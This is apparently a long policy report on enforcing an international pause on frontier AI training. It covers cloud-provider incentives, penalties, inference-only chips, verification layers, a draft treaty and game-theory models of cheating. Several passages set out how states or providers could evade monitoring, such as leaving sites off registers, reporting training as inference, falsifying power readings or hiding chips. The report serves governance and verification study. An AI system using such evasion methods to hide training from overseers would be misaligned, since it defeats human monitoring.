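Giving the first decision to the developer's home country has two drawbacks. France may not want to stop a national champion, and it would have to pay if the order was a mistake. The two-day deadline deals with the first problem but only partly with the second, because Malaysia would then bear the risk itself. A common fund, paid for by a small fee on large rentals, would cover the cost of honest mistakes for both governments.

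Members would probably insist on some grounds for refusal. A government might reasonably decline to stop a run that its own armed forces were paying for, or one on which safety-critical work depended. Developers could try to claim any such exception, so the agreement should require the refusing government to give its reasons within the same 24 hours and to keep the run below the limit while members argue. Keeping below the limit would not restrict the run for the first 13 days.

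Meeting the 24-hour deadline also requires someone on duty to receive the order. Police forces in many countries already run round-the-clock contact points for computer crime requests. A pause would need the same in each member country, with staff who can authenticate an order and know whom to call at each large data center. Without them, an alert sent on a Friday evening could go unread for two or three of the 13 days.

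## The economic interests of cloud firms and host countries

A stop order costs the provider its rent on the cluster until another customer takes the chips. How soon that happens depends on the demand for inference, which a pause does not restrict. Chips used for training can usually run inference too, so a developer that may no longer train a larger model can use them to serve its existing customers.

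Cloud companies don't generally publish separate figures for training and inference revenue. They may not know the split themselves, because they rent out chips by the hour and developers switch them between the two. Contracts, debts and chip orders give only a rough idea of what a pause would cost each group.

### What each group would lose

The large cloud firms are the best protected from a pause, at least on paper. An early draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments, about 80 percent of them non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Anthropic would therefore owe Google, Amazon and its other suppliers more than $400 billion even if it could never train a larger model.

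Whether Anthropic could pay for its computing commitments during a pause would depend on its revenue from inference. That revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The $895.4 billion of commitments in Anthropic's later prospectus averages about $47 billion a year through 2045, slightly more than its entire revenue at the second-quarter rate. The gap would be larger at first if the early years cost more than average. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the newspaper that a pause wouldn't slow growth much, because current models would keep serving customers. That is plausible for a pause of about a year, but much less certain for one of five or ten years.

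These commitments also give Anthropic and its investors a reason to oppose a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet this money on the companies moving fast and won't let them slow down.

Smaller providers are more exposed to a pause because many of them borrow against their chips. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023. Suppose a provider buys 10,000 chips at $40,000 each and borrows three quarters of the price for four years at 10 percent interest. It owes its lenders about $95 million a year and pays perhaps $10 million for electricity. If it rents out every chip at $2 an hour, it earns $175 million a year. It breaks even with 60 percent of the chips rented at that price, or with all of them rented at about $1.20 an hour. A provider that earned half its revenue from large training runs would default unless it found other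 customers quickly. If many providers were looking for inference customers at once, rental prices would fall.

Chip makers have already been paid for the chips in use, so a pause would threaten their future sales. According to the Institute for Progress, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in March 2026 that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027 and still fall short of demand. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, AMD's 4 percent and Intel's 6 percent. Investors were reacting to talk of slower progress, so those falls are weak evidence of what a binding pause would do.

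The developers trying to catch up complain the most about a pause. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He expects an industry-wide freeze to give the market to whichever company has the strongest model when it starts. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes a similar objection to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately.

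This objection is strong against a freeze on all model improvement and weaker against a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP. If the limit is close to the size of the largest existing runs, a developer six months behind is still allowed to train up to it, while the leaders have to wait. The leaders would lose some of their advantage, and customers might pay less for models that had become nearly interchangeable. But the leaders would keep their customers and their chips, which a follower can't acquire with one training run.

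Host countries would mainly lose growth. In Malaysia, 62 of the 117 approved data center projects were not yet operating in November, and investors might cancel some of them. Existing sites could keep serving inference customers, buying electricity and paying taxes. Local residents may not share their government's enthusiasm for new sites. Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers in the American midterm elections went against the industry. He takes this as support for a pause on AI itself, though voters also had power bills and new construction in mind.

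### Providers that own or compete with their customers

A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer has much more at stake than the fees it charges for computing. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Court papers from earlier that year showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. Later funding rounds have probably changed these shares, but the providers still have a conflict of interest.

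Renting the 32,600 H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $141 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider that owns 10 percent of a developer worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation reported for Anthropic's public offering, would gain $2 billion, or fourteen times the rent, if the new model raised the developer's value by 1 percent. A fine that would deter a provider earning only rent might therefore not deter one that also owns part of the developer.

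A provider that trains its own models has a different conflict, because it competes with the customers it would have to police. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes the parent companies of the three largest clouds as at once suppliers to, customers of, competitors with and investors in their own cloud customers. Those three clouds have two thirds of the market. SpaceX is in a similar position, because it supplies Anthropic and owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

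A cloud provider's financial interests could make it too lenient or too harsh toward a customer. Google might overlook an Anthropic training run that might violate the pause because it owns shares in the company, or be too quick to report the run because Anthropic competes with Gemini. A law could reduce both risks by requiring providers to send their readings to the pause authority without judging them. When a provider trains its own models, it has no customer to report, so an outside inspector has to measure the run.

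Ramzanali proposes structural separation, which would keep a cloud business apart from businesses that compete with its customers. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but breaking up companies of this size takes years, and a short pause might end before the breakup is complete. Outside inspectors could start much sooner.

### When defection pays

Suppose that serving a forbidden customer earns a provider 10 more than it could earn lawfully. The probability of detection is q, and the penalty is P. The provider's expected penalty is q × P, so compliance pays only when:

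q × P > 10

| Probability of detection (q) | Penalty needed (P) |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | More than 12.5 |
| 50 percent | More than 20 |
| 20 percent | More than 50 |
| 5 percent | More than 200 |

How much a cloud provider loses by turning away a forbidden customer depends on demand for its chips. When chips are scarce, the provider can soon rent the same chips to a lawful customer, so it loses only whatever premium the forbidden customer would have paid. When chips stand idle, it loses nearly all the rent. Allowing inference during a pause therefore makes the pause cheaper and easier to enforce, because it gives providers another way to earn money from their chips.

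A bipartisan American bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. If a pause law fined a provider that much for each day of a 90-day run, the total would be $1.8 billion. Even if the provider's extra profit were the full $141 million in rent, an 8 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But if the fine ran only from the day of a stop order, a provider that obeyed within a day would pay at most $20 million and could keep most of its profit. The fine should therefore run from the day the provider knew, or should have known, what the customer was doing.

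Raising fines also has no further effect once they exceed what a company can pay. A small provider whose assets are worth 30 after its debts faces a maximum penalty of 30, whatever the law says. At a 20 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty is only 6. To deter such a provider, the law would need criminal liability for managers, or a deposit that the company pays in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. Lenders could also help by making a violation of the pause a default under their loan contracts.

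Recent smuggling cases show how long detection can take. *5G CATS* (2026) describes charges brought in Los Angeles in August 2025 over alleged exports of Nvidia chips to China since October 2022. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging more than $300 million of illegal shipments through Malaysia and Singapore. In both cases, investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Although a conviction after such a delay can still deter other offenders, it comes too late to stop a 90-day training run.

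A single provider outside the scheme makes detection less likely for everyone inside it. In the earlier example, a developer rents 40 percent of the limit from each of three providers. If all three report, the clearing house sees 120 percent and sends an alert. If one is outside the scheme, the clearing house sees only 80 percent and sends no alert, so only an informant or a lucky inspection would reveal the run. If this lowers q, the probability of detection, from 80 to 30 percent, and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty for the two reporting providers falls from 16 to 6. Compliance then no longer pays for either of them, even though neither their conduct nor the law has changed.

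The same applies to countries. As more governments join, forbidden customers have fewer places to go and will pay more, so the reward for the last country outside the scheme rises. An honest provider can also reasonably object to giving up the rent when the customer will train the same model elsewhere. Better monitoring would raise q again, but it costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries and concludes that cooperation can hold if deterring a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

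### How Singapore and Malaysia responded to the American rule

The American export rule of November 2026 offers some evidence of how host countries treat another government's controls. Singapore responded within hours, and it tried to negotiate better terms rather than refuse. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with the Americans. They wanted "trusted access for Singapore companies". They also said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls.

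Singapore has reason to want better terms. Garekar describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licenses for advanced chips but Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't. Garekar also writes that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

Malaysia also accommodated Washington by fitting its disclosure plan to the American controls and promising to advise data centers against serving the blacklisted companies. Neither government could easily ignore the rule, because both countries' data centers depend on American chips and Washington had threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

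*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) shows most clearly how the rule burdens operators. They must obtain licenses for large Chinese clients by the February deadline and find out whom their customers serve, but their long-term contracts may not entitle them to that information. The law firm advises them to estimate how much revenue they could lose and to prepare for interruptions in service. It adds that Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, which could hurt host countries more than the rule does.

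A pause might cause less resentment than the export rule in one respect, because it would apply to American companies too. But it would also restrict a host's other customers, whereas the rule targets mainly Chinese ones. These reactions also came from the first weeks, when complying mostly meant issuing statements. Complying will be harder when an operator has to give up a paying customer.

### Ways to make compliance pay

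| Measure | What it changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Common start date | Nobody loses customers by stopping first | Developers about to start a large run |
| Compensation | Lowers the gain from defecting | Taxpayers, or a levy on large rentals |
| Chip supply conditional on compliance | Raises the penalty | Chip makers, if they lose sales |
| Loss of market access | Raises the penalty | The violator and its customers |
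| Exemptions for permitted work | Lower the gain from defecting | Whoever has to check the exempt work |

A common start date addresses companies' fear of losing ground to rivals, which already shapes their policies. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that each week of restraint gives rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But developers would rush to start training runs before a common date, so the pause should cover runs already under way, or the notice period should be much shorter than a training run.

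Fully compensating the owners of a million H100s that a pause left idle for a year would cost $17.5 billion, at $2 an hour in lost rent. It would be cheaper to let the owners use the chips for inference and make up the difference between what they earn and the old price. If the chips earned $1.50 an hour, that would cost $4.4 billion. A 2025 contract between Nvidia and CoreWeave shows how a guarantee might work. Under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed to buy, until 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. A government offering such a guarantee should limit it to chips that were on the register before the announcement, so that nobody installs chips just to collect the money.

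Chip makers have leverage as long as demand exceeds supply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies can't get enough chips. Nvidia could refuse to supply a violator and sell the same chips to another company at little cost. The threat would weaken if a long pause reduced demand. It also works only if the buyer's government wants the chips. The US government approved sales to several Chinese companies, but the Chinese government didn't let them buy, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it owns shares in some of its customers, including CoreWeave.

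Losing access to a market is a serious threat to a company that sells worldwide. A cloud provider could lose its government contracts, for example, and a developer could lose the right to sell its model. Neither threat matters much to a military laboratory or to a developer that wants the new model only for its own research.

The broadest exemption would cover all inference. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to enforce a temporary pause is to require companies to use all their computing power for external inference, meaning answers for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from their chips, but a developer's own researchers couldn't use them for experiments. The authority would have to check that the outside customers were genuine, since a developer could set up a company to buy answers on its behalf.

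### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building the restriction on training into the chips. Under a "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that such a pause might last ten years.

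An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed to adjust a model's parameters, and might run only models that regulators had approved. In the strictest design, the approved model's parameters are part of the circuit, so no software can alter them. According to Mint, chips for a single model already exist, but few companies want them because developers replace their models so often. A pause would keep models in use for longer and make such chips a better investment.

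Inference-only chips would preserve inference revenue, because developers could keep selling model outputs and clouds could keep renting out chips. Chip makers would have a new product to sell. A provider that had only these chips would need far less monitoring, because it wouldn't have to distinguish training from inference, and a customer who split its work among ten such providers still couldn't train a frontier model.

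The chip industry is concentrated enough to make enforcing a pause conceivable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. It concludes that governments could monitor or halt production, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

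The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Until the inference-only chips have replaced the old ones, the pause would need the same registers, customer checks and monitoring as any other. Designing a new chip and producing it in large numbers usually takes years, so the new chips would do little to enforce the pause in its first year or two.

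Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Fithian argues that chips are expensive and leave long paper trails in sales and tax records. But the remaining 0.1 percent could still matter. At $40,000 each, the $1 trillion of chips that Nvidia expected to sell through 2027 would be about 25 million chips, and 0.1 percent of those is 25,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in four to six months. With 25,000 similar chips, the same computation would take 16 to 24 months, a small part of a ten-year pause. Someone would have to gather the missing chips in one place, power them and keep them hidden all that time, and would end up with a model no better than Astra unless training methods had improved. Training methods probably would have improved by then, and Krueger and his co-authors expect more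 efficient training to make cheating easier to hide.

The proposal also shifts some of the losses rather than eliminating them. It would phase out training-capable chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Small providers use those chips as collateral for loans, and would still owe the debt if they had to give the chips up early. If the phase-out took five or six years, most of the chips would be due for replacement anyway. A faster one would require governments to buy them back.

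Customers might also pay more. The authors warn that developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators restrain them. Fixed models also create a safety problem. A developer normally corrects a dangerous flaw by training the model further, but if the parameters are built into the circuit, someone has to replace the chip. The authors would allow internationally supervised "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work, and developers could presumably retrain flawed models there.

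AI capabilities could keep growing even if no one trained a larger model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which models barely improve but AI systems gain new abilities because developers use much more computing power on each answer. Inference-only chips would make that computing power cheaper. A government worried about dangerous capabilities might then have to limit inference too, which would reduce the revenue that makes the hardwired pause attractive to industry.

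## Checking that rival governments keep the pause

A fine deters a cloud provider only if the provider's government wants to collect it. Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one secretly breaks the agreement. It can leave a military data center off the register, order its cloud companies to report the training run as inference, or have the power company falsify the meter readings. The clearing house would find nothing wrong, even if it added up the figures correctly.

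The companies might have no legal way to refuse, and an employee could go to prison for warning the other country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each therefore needs evidence that the other can't easily fake.

### Six ways to check another country's data centers

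Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organization RAND, interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The paper describes six kinds of evidence, called layers, for checking whether governments comply with an agreement. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which is the kind a pause would restrict.

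An inspector has to determine whether the declared computation took place as described, and whether any undeclared computation took place, either on known chips or in a hidden data center. Each layer could in principle help answer both questions.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, model and data a chip used | Simple versions are common; states could probably defeat them |
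| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and software |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs tamper-proof enclosures and better models of power use |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start now |
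| National intelligence | Any of the above | In use, but hard to prove to other countries |

The chips' own security features could check compliance most precisely, but both governments would have to trust the chipmaker. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a log from an American chip, since the designer could have built in a way to falsify it. Network taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because both sides can examine the devices before installation. Technicians can also add some versions to existing chips.

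Sensors work best when inspectors also rerun part of the declared work. The developer hands over encrypted copies of its code, data and regular checkpoints. An inspector picks a stretch between two checkpoints, and a small cluster that both countries have secured runs it again. If the result matches, that part of the declaration is probably true. Repeating one hour of a run on 32,600 H100s would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s about 33 hours, so inspectors could check only small samples.

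The inspector then has to find out whether the chips did anything else. An operator might declare a run at 35 percent utilization when the chips could have reached 50 percent. The chips could then have done 43 percent more work than declared, and the extra work might be a second training run. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating a workload's best possible utilization as an unsolved problem. They also list detecting code and data designed to pass the repeat test.

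Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until these have been developed and tested much further. Early in a pause, governments would have to rely mainly on people. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A company with thousands of employees is more likely to have a whistleblower than a military project with fifty carefully chosen staff.

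*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cruder controls to these methods. One is to connect chips only by slow cables. Training normally moves far more data between chips than inference does, so the chips could serve a chatbot but would train a large model very slowly. Inspectors could install such cables with present technology, but the cables would limit training less as developers improved techniques like DiLoCo, which exchange data rarely. Another control is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless a regulator renews its permission. This requires changing the chip's built-in software and protecting those changes from tampering.

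Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a government afraid of getting caught. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. A pause that began next year would therefore need inspectors inside data centers for much of its duration.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The institute, an American non-profit, believes that building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. A technical body would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections, but either government could veto its decisions.

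| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions such as medical uses |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. The separate limit on existing models keeps a developer from substantially improving a large model that anyone can download.

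**Chips.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data center within 120 days. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would update their lists every 90 days, and nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors would watch the declared sites continuously. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

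The number 16 follows from the training limits. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore keep a few chips at home but could not complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the Executive Council could cap annual production.

The draft bans research that would make general AI models much more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

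Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to current methods without attracting much attention. American courts might also object. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

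A member that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, though no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone from sending a large model's checkpoint over a network in that time.

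The larger weakness is that the council decides by consensus. While its only members are the United States and China, either can block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other and giving them everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also count against the government that did it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation.

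The coalition would first respond to a country that breaks the rules with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt that country's AI development. Those threats might work against a small state, but sanctions on the United States or China would be costly for everyone, and an attack on a data center in either country could start a war. If one of them broke the pause, the main penalty would be that the other would start training again.

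**Staged entry.** The agreement would begin with information exchanges and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as political support grew. Chips could come under control in stages too. Scher and colleagues sketch a version in which members declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Large sites are easy to find, so inspectors could start there while preparing to look for smaller ones. But the owners of smaller sites would have more time to hide their chips.

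### What nuclear and chemical inspections have in common with a pause

Most of the draft has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. It took effect in 1994, and inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in its first few years. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed.

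START I is the weakest comparison because governments owned all the missiles. Each government could count its own and order its armed forces to scrap the ones it chose. AI chips belong to companies, which have shareholders, lenders and customers with contracts. The American government would need a law to control the chips, and if it seized them, it would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The draft avoids most of these problems by leaving chips with their owners, though owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

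Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring private companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemicals are a closer match for chips than missiles are, because one plant may produce ingredients for both medicines and weapons.

The comparison doesn't hold when cloud providers rent computing to customers. Unlike a chemical company, which knows what it makes, a cloud provider may not know what a customer computes or who the final customer is. Each missile also counted toward one country's limit, but the developer, the cloud provider and the data center may come under three different governments. The draft covers all three by requiring each member to control both the sites and the companies in its jurisdiction, but each government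 could still wait for another to act.

Training an AI model also leaves less physical evidence than enriching uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and collect the particles that enrichment leaves behind, even long afterwards. A training run heats the chips and produces a file that someone can copy to another country.

The chemical convention makes challenge inspections harder to block than the draft does. Its executive council can stop one only with a three-quarters majority, so the country facing inspection can't stop it alone. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and a right to inspect has limited value if governments consider it too provocative to use.

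The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left and built them too. Most people still regard the treaty as a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues couldn't accept a similar record for an AI pause, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. But someone who wants a pause mainly to gain a year or two for safety work could tolerate some violations.

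### How small a hidden data center can be

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcing a pause agreement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and having inspectors find existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on the first problem than on either of the others.

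A measure's enforcement breaking point is the size below which a forbidden project is too small for the measure to work. Monitoring known chips has no such point in principle, because inspectors can monitor each chip or cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also works for small numbers of chips, as long as a few factories make them all. Searching for hidden chips stops working at a much larger project size.

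Small data centers are hard to identify because they look like many other buildings. The last column of the table below gives the largest training run each data center could complete in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Size in H100s | What an observer might notice | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this small | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
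| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tries to hide them. That conclusion rests on one test, in which software found every data center above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

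A lower limit is harder to enforce by satellite. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,600 H100s, which satellites would probably find if nobody hid them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period takes only about 330, which satellites probably wouldn't find. Scher and colleagues choose a much lower limit, which makes a dangerous model less likely but means that enforcement relies much more on informants, sales records and domestic police.

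Better training methods would bring even a high limit closer to the point where verification fails. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 32,600 H100s to train today will take about 10,900 in a year and 3,600 in two. Satellites would stop being useful for detecting that model's training after little more than a year. This is the best argument for the research restrictions, though it assumes that progress would continue at its pre-pause rate even when developers couldn't test their ideas in large runs.

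Sales records help put an upper limit on the number of chips anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If one government had all of those, and they were equivalent to H100s, it could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors can't rule that out, though the chips are probably scattered among many owners.

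The search would matter most at the start, because if monitors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow and becomes less useful as chips fail or go out of date. But all these estimates assume that each government enforces the rules honestly at home. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other, or what either would do after finding a violation.

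### How long an agreement could last

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Learning from the leader at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

Both countries then agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster, so the leader has less time to discover the secret project and resume its own development.

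Gan gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a cheat discovered in time gets 1.0, because the other country restarts and both race. If p is the probability of discovery in time, keeping the pause pays as long as:

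p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 percent. The probability depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other, m, and on the time available for discovery, w:

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would produce if someone were cheating. To reach 32 percent, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so halving the available time, w, doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by keeping the pause instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. With m at that limit, w must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

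| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

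In Gan's simulation, an agreement that also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, provided inspectors can verify the research. Keeping the pause then has a value of 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can last until month 25.5.

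Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, extending cooperation to month 31.8 even without the additional safety research. The model stops applying at that point, but the agreement doesn't collapse. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain, and a follower that began cheating then would need all of them to catch up, so later cheating couldn't succeed before the planned restart.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation works |
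|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

These are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan chose the monitoring cost and the values that countries place on survival and control of AI as illustrations, and says that no evidence supports any particular figure for those values. When he uses the much higher risks from his own simulation, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. He also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Even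 when cooperation is possible, both countries may end up racing because each expects the other to.

Deterring a rational government is also easier than preventing all cheating. At the start of the example, monitoring would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project, and 68 percent of attempts would succeed. Under Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10 percent would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either side. A government that considered one successful violation catastrophic would have to pay for far more monitoring than it takes to make cheating unprofitable.

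The model is most useful for showing that growth in computing power shortens the time to respond. The production cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would slow this process, as would a switch to inference-only chips. If computing power didn't grow, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. But a cap would lose chip makers a great deal of business, which makes it harder to agree on than a limit on training alone.

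### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to allow inspections. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place, so it can't yet count as progress toward a pause.

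An incident channel could be valuable even if governments hadn't agreed to limit training. If AI agents attacked Chinese companies from American servers, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the channel depends on each side telling the truth, and it gives neither a way to check the other's claims.

It would fit the first stage of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. The two countries could next exchange lists of their largest data centers, and each could partly check the other's list by satellite. They could also test network taps and repeated training runs on a small cluster that contains no secrets. Neither step would require them to stop anything, and both would show whether the technology works before a pause depended on it.

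### A pause without China

If China stayed out of the pause, the United States and its allies could still stop their own developers, but only for as long as they were willing to let their lead shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk estimates a similar lead. In Gan's analysis, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, though he doesn't claim to describe China specifically.

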